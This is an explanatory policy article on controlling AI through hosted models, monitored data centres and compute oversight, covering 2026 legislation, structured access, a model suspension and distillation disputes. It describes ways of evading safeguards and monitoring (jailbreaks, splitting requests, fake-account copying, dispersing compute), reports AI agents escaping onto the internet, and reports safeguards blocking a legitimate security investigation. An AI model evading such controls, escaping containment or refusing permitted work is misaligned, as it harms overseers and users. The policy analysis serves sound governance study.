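# Enforcing AI restrictions through the cloud: hosted models, monitored data centres and thin clients

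## What centrally mediated computing is and what it would enforce

Centrally mediated computing is any arrangement in which a program runs only through someone other than its user, or only with that party's continuing permission. Examples include a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers and a games console that starts only software its maker has approved. The attraction for AI policy is that a ban on a dangerous program is easier to enforce if the program can run only where a company or a regulator can see it and switch it off. The drawback is that the same company or regulator may also see and switch off much more than dangerous programs.

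### A ban on a kind of software

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence", a term whose definition the sponsors changed within the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence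 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025; AGORA's copy), also had a clause about easy modification. This clause matters for enforcement because it makes a program's legal status depend on what its holder could turn it into.

In addition to banning superintelligence, the bill would pause "advanced" AI systems, meaning those whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Developers would submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*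 (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution, loss of the charter and a permanent end to business. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill also prohibits acquiring and distributing superintelligence, and that people with no tie to any company could be imprisoned if they broke the law recklessly. On paper, the bill covers a hobbyist with a downloaded file as well as a laboratory with a data centre. It is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as the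 Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but any law with the same aim would face the same difficulty.

That difficulty is finding the violation. The sponsors' summary gives the new agency a duty to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide adds that the agency could inspect systems before release and order them disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. These powers work well enough when the agency already knows about the system and can locate the company running it. The summary gives no method for finding a developer who never applied for a charter, or for reaching every copy of a file that has been copied many times. Even the owner of the machines can be slow to notice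 trouble. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got onto the internet without permission, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Sanders had proposed a blunter measure in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Building sites are easier for inspectors to find than programs because they are visible from the road.

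### Why software is hard to restrict

Most dangerous goods, such as the enriched uranium that governments control, are scarce, heavy or hard to make. Software can be copied for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. Stealing a copy also leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

A general-purpose computer runs any program its owner loads, within the limits of its speed and memory. Its processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next, and nothing in that cycle depends on what the program is for. An AI model runs on the same multiplications as a weather simulation or a video game. A manufacturer can add a component that checks which programs may start, but someone has to decide which ones to allow.

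Much of the policy discussion starts from the difference between chips and the other ingredients of AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that computing hardware is the most governable ingredient. Large clusters of chips draw enough power to be noticeable, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies can make the advanced ones. They add that restricting access to data, algorithms or finished models is much more difficult. Every form of centrally mediated computing is an attempt to control software through the hardware it runs on.

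### Models, training and chips

A present-day AI model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers that a fairly short program combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets anyone download the weights, while users have "hosted-only" access if the developer keeps the weights and answers requests from its own servers.

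Training sets the model's weights. Computers repeatedly feed the model text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Running the model afterwards doesn't change the weights. The work in both cases is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one), and running takes two. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat under the Sanders-Casar line. Writing a 500-token reply takes about 7 × 10^13, so the computation used to train the model once could produce about 90 billion such replies.

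Training a model is rare and takes an enormous amount of computing, while running one takes far less and can be done almost anywhere. The weights file contains no reliable record of how much training went into it. That figure is in the developer's and data centre's logs, and an official who found the file on a laptop could only estimate it.

To estimate how much hardware a given number of operations requires, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. An H100 performs up to roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, one H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 2,900 would need 100 days.

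The number of operations used to train a system is only a rough proxy for how dangerous it is, though. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Thirty H100s could do that in about 100 days. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous system of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

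### Four degrees of control

Proposals differ in how much of the world's computing they would put under someone else's control. Four degrees cover most of the range.

| Degree of control | Who comes under watch | What the controller can stop | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-only access: the most capable models are available only as services on their providers' servers | Users of those models | A request, an account, or the model itself | All other software, on any computer |
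| Monitored data centres: large concentrations of AI chips operate only in monitored facilities | The operators of those facilities and their large customers | Large training runs and large-scale running of models | Personal computers and small clusters |
| Licensed devices: each device needs an online licence or runs only approved software | Every owner of a covered device | A program, or the whole device | Approved programs, and devices too weak to fall under the rule |
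| Thin clients: users hold a screen and a keyboard, and all substantial computing is remote | Everyone who uses a computer | Any program, file or account | Trivial local tasks, and whatever the server's operator allows |

To see what separates them in practice, suppose that someone steals the 140-gigabyte file of a banned model.

Under hosted-only access, the developer could refuse dangerous requests and close accounts for as long as the model stayed on its servers. Someone who stole the weights could rent chips from another company and run the model with no refusals, so this control depends on the weights staying secret.

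Monitored data centres make it harder to rent chips. A facility's operator would establish who its large customers are, record how many chips each one uses and for how long, and cut off any job that broke the rules. The thief would then have to use hardware outside the system. The model needs at least two H100s at two bytes per weight, but a common form of compression reduces each weight to half a byte. The compressed model takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. It would run more slowly there, with some loss of quality, and serve one user instead of thousands.

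Licensed devices extend the restriction to desktop computers. Such a device either checks for an approval before starting a program or stops working when its permission lapses and the network does not renew it. To use the stolen file, a thief would then have to defeat the check or find a computer from before the rule. A thin client can do little more than display what a distant server sends, so it is not worth attacking. Under either system, people could still use old computers until the machines wear out or the law compels their owners to hand them in.

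A government could adopt these measures in any order. It could require hosted-only access for a handful of models without restricting any chips, or monitor data centres while still permitting open-weight releases. Licensed devices and thin clients are a larger step because they would also affect people who have no interest in AI.

### From shared mainframes to the cloud and back to the terminal

Central control of computing is older than the personal computer. In the 1960s a computer cost so much that a whole institution would share one. Under time-sharing, which MIT researchers demonstrated in 1961, many people typed at terminals wired to a single mainframe that switched rapidly among their programs. The staff who ran the mainframe issued accounts, rationed hours and could stop any job. The personal computer ended most users' dependence on a shared machine and its staff. The Altair 8800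 kit went on sale in 1975, the Apple II in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981, and an owner could load a program from a disk without anyone else learning of it.

Computing has since become more centralised again, mostly because customers found it convenient. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006. Email, documents and business software moved to their providers' machines, and in 2008 Apple opened an App Store for a phone that ran only software Apple had approved. Most people now use the largest AI models much as a student in 1965 used the mainframe, by typing at a device that does little of the computing. But anyone who dislikes a cloud service's terms can still buy a personal computer.

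Companies buy thin clients by choice. Microsoft's Windows 365 Link, on sale since 2025, is a small box that stores no programs or files and connects its user to a desktop on Microsoft's servers. Employers like such devices because a stolen one holds no data and one administrator can update thousands of them. A mandated thin client might be the same device, but a commercial buyer chooses the provider, can leave it, and may also keep ordinary computers, which a mandate would prohibit. Commercial use therefore shows that remote computing works for a lot of office work. It is much weaker evidence of how the public would react to having no alternative, or how well the system would hold against people determined to get round it.

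### Four positions and what divides them

The most limited proposal is to keep the most capable models on their providers' servers and leave the rest of computing as it is. A broader one would monitor only large data centres. Heim and colleagues lean this way when they recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. A third camp argues that if dangerous software can run on an ordinary machine, every capable machine must be controlled, through either licences or thin clients. Opponents of all such control over general-purpose computers would instead punish harmful acts by law, protect likely targets, and let people control their own machines.

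Much of this disagreement is about facts, starting with how much hardware dangerous software needs. Monitoring data centres may be enough as long as it needs thousands of chips. If it comes to need only one desktop, that monitoring will miss it and the argument for licensed devices gets stronger. Heim and colleagues expect the hardware needed for any given ability to keep shrinking, but they also expect the most capable models to remain in few hands for as long as larger training runs keep yielding improvements. Which of these trends matters more depends on whether the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of ability or from being ahead of everyone else.

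If an operator can tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones by their power use and network traffic, it doesn't need to read its customers' data. Otherwise, it must either inspect the jobs themselves or let some forbidden ones through.

The remaining three questions concern the drawbacks. The first is about surveillance, legal rights and abuse. Heim and colleagues favour governing hardware but warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The second is whether central control makes computing more secure, since a central operator can quickly repair a flaw everywhere, but an intruder who gets into the centre may reach everyone at once. The third is the economic burden, which is greatest for the proposals with the widest reach, because a rule for every capable computer affects every business that owns one.

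## The case for keeping the most capable models on hosted servers

The main argument for hosted-only access, the mildest of the four degrees of control, is that the developer can still act after discovering a mistake. While the model stays on its servers, the developer can filter requests, keep a record of them, limit the model to people it has vetted, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded. If someone finds a year later that the model gives real help with making a pathogen, the developer can take down its download page, but existing copies will still work. Nobody can list all the abilities of a new model on the day it comes out, so supporters want developers to be able to reverse a release.

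### Structured access

The usual name for this position, structured access, comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). The leading example at the time was GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet. Researchers who worried about misuse were mostly debating which findings to publish. Shevlane thought they were missing an option, because a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

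Publishing a model with part of it withheld works badly by comparison. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about its offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This made the model unusable until someone found a substitute for the code online, after which they could use it without restriction. No partial release would have allowed only the harmless conversations.

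Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. OpenAI sorted GPT-3's uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping these rules by retraining the model or building their own version. Open weights lack modification and reproduction controls, so use controls fail too, because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. Shevlane also considered protections for models that run on users' own machines, including licence keys, encrypted weights and extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone alters them, but called this an uphill struggle.

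Shevlane gave two replies to the objection that hosting concentrates power in the developers' hands. The first was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as they already do for shops that sell alcohol. The second was that handing out a technology doesn't necessarily spread power. Handcuffs, for example, mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests. The handcuffs comparison is weak for a general-purpose assistant, which a small firm or a lone researcher can use without special authority. The reply about regulation is better, but it moves the power to governments instead of dispersing it.

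### What happens to one request

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with far more elaborate controls than GPT-3 had. Suppose a user asks the model to find a security flaw in a program and write code to exploit it.

When a request arrives, the server first checks whether the account that sent it is in good standing, which models it may use and how much of its allowance is left. A hobbyist and a vetted security company can therefore send the same prompt and get different treatment.

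Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then check for dangerous requests and attempts to trick the main model. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and efforts to copy the model. If they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user is notified of the switch. Our user would probably get an answer from Opus 4.8.

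A request that passes the filter reaches Fable, which Anthropic has also trained to decline dangerous tasks. Classifiers then check the answer, since a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful reply. Anthropic stores all traffic on models of this class for 30 days and says it uses these records only for safety. The records help because an attacker can split one job into 50 innocent-looking requests, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at them together. If the provider finds abuse, it can close the account and retrain the classifier, and the new version then checks every user's next request.

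The filters make many mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong. At that error rate, passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes much more sense than closing the account. Anthropic reported at launch that its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it also admitted that it was sending most biology and chemistry questions to the older model for now.

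Such mistakes can hurt the people the filters should protect. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked leading hosted models for help investigating an intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank.

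Determined attackers will also get past the filters sometimes. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic expects somebody will eventually succeed. The case for hosting therefore depends more on the provider's ability to notice and repair a breach than on the filters.

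### Staged release in 2026

A host can also widen access in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before others had a similar model. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters lifted, to the vetted group. In September OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

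The head start was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough. Many organisations take longer than that to update their software. Anthropic also decided for itself when its safeguards were ready, and it had a financial interest in the decision because it had announced a confidential filing for a stock-market listing eight days before the launch. Staged release gives a developer time to be careful but does not require it to use that time.

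### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order requiring an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

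The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the directive, that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to play down the finding, but if the results are right, the order removed very little danger.

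One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. No export order could have disabled the copies that people had already downloaded. The government could suspend Fable because Anthropic had kept it on hosted servers, with filters and logs. Meanwhile, a downloadable model that could do the same task stayed in use.

Customers lost Fable on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and through resellers such as Amazon's cloud, although the other Claude models kept running. Subscribers had expected to use Fable at no extra charge until 22 June but got only about three days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5, but only for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government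 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its future models.

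Supporters of hosting can fairly say that withdrawal worked. Anthropic had a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet it took the product offline at once, changed it, and put it back. But the episode undermines Shevlane's reassurance about public oversight, because the officials in charge published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that requirement.

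Officials also asked companies to restrict access to their models. Bove, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company resisted. OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A future order aimed at foreigners would not have to affect everyone if providers know who their users are. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig accordingly advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

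### The dispute over open weights

Keeping one company's model on its servers achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable one. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It was still far behind them on cybersecurity.

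US officials had already considered restrictions several times. PPC Land (2026), citing an Axios investigation, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. The White House considered an order that would have let American firms run Chinese models on their servers only if they vouched for the models' security and agreed to pay for the damage from any breach. Officials who worried about harming innovation stopped both plans. After Kimi K3, the White House came to favour bans on particular models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

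On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signers conceded that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, that defenders need tools of similar strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

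The list of signers changed quickly, which has caused some confusion about who supported what. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* counted 25 signers at first, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signers a few days after publication, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August, but Anthropic never signed.

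Most of the parties had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their clouds. Anthropic and OpenAI face price pressure from cheap Chinese models. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying to restrict those models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts can be true, since a company may want limits on particular Chinese models without wanting to ban all open-weight models.

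Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, holds that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because released weights are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. Yet in his post, Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using them, because he thinks attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale copying of hosted models, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that this testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

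Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, has argued that barring companies from hosting or using unapproved models would be enough, without policing downloads. The argument has merit, because the largest open-weight models need more hardware than a household owns, so many people who use them do so on a company's servers. A regulator can find a hosting company far more easily than a downloaded file. The host could also run the same filters and keep the same logs as the original developer, although it couldn't stop a customer from taking the freely available weights elsewhere.

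Whether the measure would be enough depends on the harm. It would do much to limit American firms' dependence on Chinese suppliers, and it would keep most people from casually misusing the largest models. It would do almost nothing to stop a criminal group that has its own chips or an account with a foreign host, as Amodei's objection implies.

The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to release more open-weight models. It cites Hugging Face figures for February 2025 to February 2026, in which Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads and American ones 36.5%. It attributes this partly to irregular American releases, which developers cannot plan around. The leading laboratories are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute would grant it on the condition that any laboratory using the protection releases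 capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal could coexist with hosted-only access for the newest models, and it addresses the complaint that hosting leaves the open market to China. But evaluators would have to judge both what a model can do when tested and what someone could make it do by retraining it, and nobody could recall the model after release if they judged wrongly. A fixed schedule would put pressure on them to approve. The proposal itself describes a narrow range between models too weak to compete and models too risky to publish.

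### What Washington has decided since

By mid-November 2026 the US government had not banned any open-weight model. As of 15 October it had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, one of the companies the measure would cover, said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers.

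On 16 November the administration issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule, which took effect immediately, requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users. It may make the next Chinese model harder to train, but it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

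### Copying a model through its answers

Stealing a model's weights would immediately end hosted control over it, but a rival may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The weights stay on the original server, but the developer still gets many examples of good work without paying for the research and training behind them.

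Collecting answers from a hosted model is cheap. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million tokens of output, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. Shevlane had suggested quotas on queries as a defence. But if a provider allowed each account 100 answers a day, someone trying to copy the model with 1,000 fake accounts would still collect a million answers in ten days.

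The laboratories describe the practice as industrial in scale. Anthropic has reported large numbers of requests and fake accounts, and admits that it can often identify those accounts only after much of the copying is done. Outsiders cannot easily check such reports, because the evidence is in the companies' private logs. The companies also benefit from the claim, which presents their cheapest competitors as thieves and supports their request for antitrust protection. But the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued a similar warning in September 2026. The signers of the July letter replied that distillation is also a common and legitimate method, and that the law should deal with misappropriation separately.

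The best-known accusation comes from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said Moonshot used distillation from Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The Manhattan Institute identifies that model as Fable. Fable had been open to the public for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so copied answers could have gone into a late stage of training but are unlikely to account for most of K3's ability.

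Amodei estimates that distillation can bring a copier to within a few months of the American leaders, but not level with them. If so, hosting the best models delays the point at which a copier can publish a near-equivalent without the safeguards. The filters help somewhat, because when Fable passes a hacking question to Opus 4.8, the copier gets Opus 4.8's answer rather than Fable's. But Fable still answers ordinary programming questions, and hacking draws heavily on programming skill.

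Providers can make copying harder by restricting what all customers can do. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users, including honest developers, from modifying the history of a conversation, because copiers had used such changes to extract the model's reasoning.

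## The case for monitoring only large data centres

Hosted-only access does not stop a developer who ignores the rules and is unknown to the government. Supporters of data-centre monitoring think it could reveal such a developer, because nobody can currently train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without thousands of specialised chips. Large clusters of these chips are costly and hard to hide, so a state could monitor them and leave laptops, phones and office servers alone.

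The argument depends on how long a small group of chips would take to do the same work. The times below assume the same training speed as earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 750 | 9 hours | 39 days | 13 months |
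| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The last column is the threshold above which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause AI systems. Someone with 16 chips would need half a century to reach it, while someone with 10,000 would need a month but would have to buy or rent the chips without anyone noticing. These figures assume today's training methods, which keep getting more efficient, and chips close enough together to exchange data quickly.

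### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Many AI developers rent their chips because building a data centre costs so much up front. Compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips, deal with developers before training starts and can measure how much computing each one uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators make use of this position by giving providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

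In its role as securer, the provider protects the start-up's weights, algorithms and training data from theft, in the building and over the network. Hosted-only access also depends on this protection.

As record keeper, the provider logs which customer used how many chips and for how long. It already collects most of this information for billing. Here it would log 1.44 million chip-hours and could calculate, without opening any of the customer's files, that this was enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations at the rate assumed above. If someone later used the finished model in an attack, investigators could trace the training back to a named company.

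As verifier, the provider checks the start-up's identity and whether its reports are true. If the start-up had reported a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations to the government, the provider could see from the log that this left three-quarters of the computing unexplained, and would have reason to ask about it. The rest might have had an innocent use, such as running a finished model for paying customers. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop ways to tell large training runs from other work, using information they mostly hold already. They don't think a provider can establish what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

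As an enforcer, the provider could use what it has learned to refuse to rent chips to a developer that lacks a required licence, or to shut down a system that was spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm.

Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to some travellers, and banks do similar work to prevent money laundering. But unlike airlines, which have no particular stake in whether a given passenger flies, the largest compute providers either develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the rules to companies that use their own chips, so that a developer could not avoid them by declining to count itself as a customer. Such a company would still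 be reporting on itself, so a regulator would probably need its own inspectors or auditors for the firms that train the most capable models.

A customer could also split a job among several providers, so that each sees only part of it, or move the work to a country with weaker rules. To address the first problem, providers would need to share records with a regulator. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the second and say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it.

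### Know your customer

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed a way to handle the identity check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Compute providers would verify the identity of customers who buy more than a set amount of computing, as banks must before opening an account. Government and industry would set the threshold high enough to exempt developers far from the frontier, and would revise it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

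Egan and Heim argued that control through cloud providers would be more precise than limits on chip sales. A seller can do little about a chip after shipping it, but a provider can cap how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also wanted to close a gap in US export law, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the same ones.

An identity check is least useful against a customer with a clean record. A new company with respectable directors would pass, whatever it intended to train. But passing the check is harder than opening thousands of fake accounts, as people do to copy hosted models. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, our start-up's 30 days would cost nearly $3 million, and a provider has good commercial reasons to find out who will pay a bill that large.

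### A treaty to stop frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, would go much further. Its staff drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included as many countries as possible. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

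The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not need approval. The ban starts at a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, low enough to cover some models that companies have already released with open weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will probably make a 10^24 model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

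To enforce these thresholds, the treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would rarely affect a household, though it would affect a university department with three eight-chip servers.

The 16-chip limit helps enforce the upper threshold much better than the lower one. A cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find out about it. But it would need only 18 days to reach 10^22, so the approval requirement for medium-sized runs would depend largely on people obeying the law. Ten such clusters working together could also reach 10^24 in about six months if communicating over the internet didn't slow them down. It would slow them somewhat, perhaps a lot, but a regulator would still have to check that small clusters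 were really separate.

### Finding, moving and inspecting the chips

The coalition would first have to locate existing chips. Sales and shipping records would show where many of them went, and owners would have to report what they held. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the rest by studying power consumption and public information, listening to whistleblowers, and carrying out challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. Owners of large clusters would then have to move their chips into monitored facilities or accept monitoring at their current sites. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them.

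Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even with chip production growing so fast, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock. As the table above shows, 10,000 missing H100s could do 10^25 operations in a month. Voluntary registration would not be enough either, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

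Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would start by checking whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. For approved training runs, they would also check that the developer used only methods on an agreed list. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would reduce the need for visits and allow more kinds of harmless work. It would still have to search for hidden chips, because their owners could decline to install the update that remote checks require.

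The treaty would also ban research into more efficient AI algorithms. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and an unusually good idea can bring two years' worth of this progress at once. If this continued, they write, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and think doing so would be morally undesirable, so they would stop the research instead. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

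The treaty leaves owners of ordinary computers unmonitored partly because it monitors a group of scientists, so a state cannot simply watch the chips and leave everyone else alone. Research is also much harder to detect than training. It can happen in a notebook or a conversation, and a small experiment may need no more than the 16 chips that anyone could own.

### The costs its supporters concede

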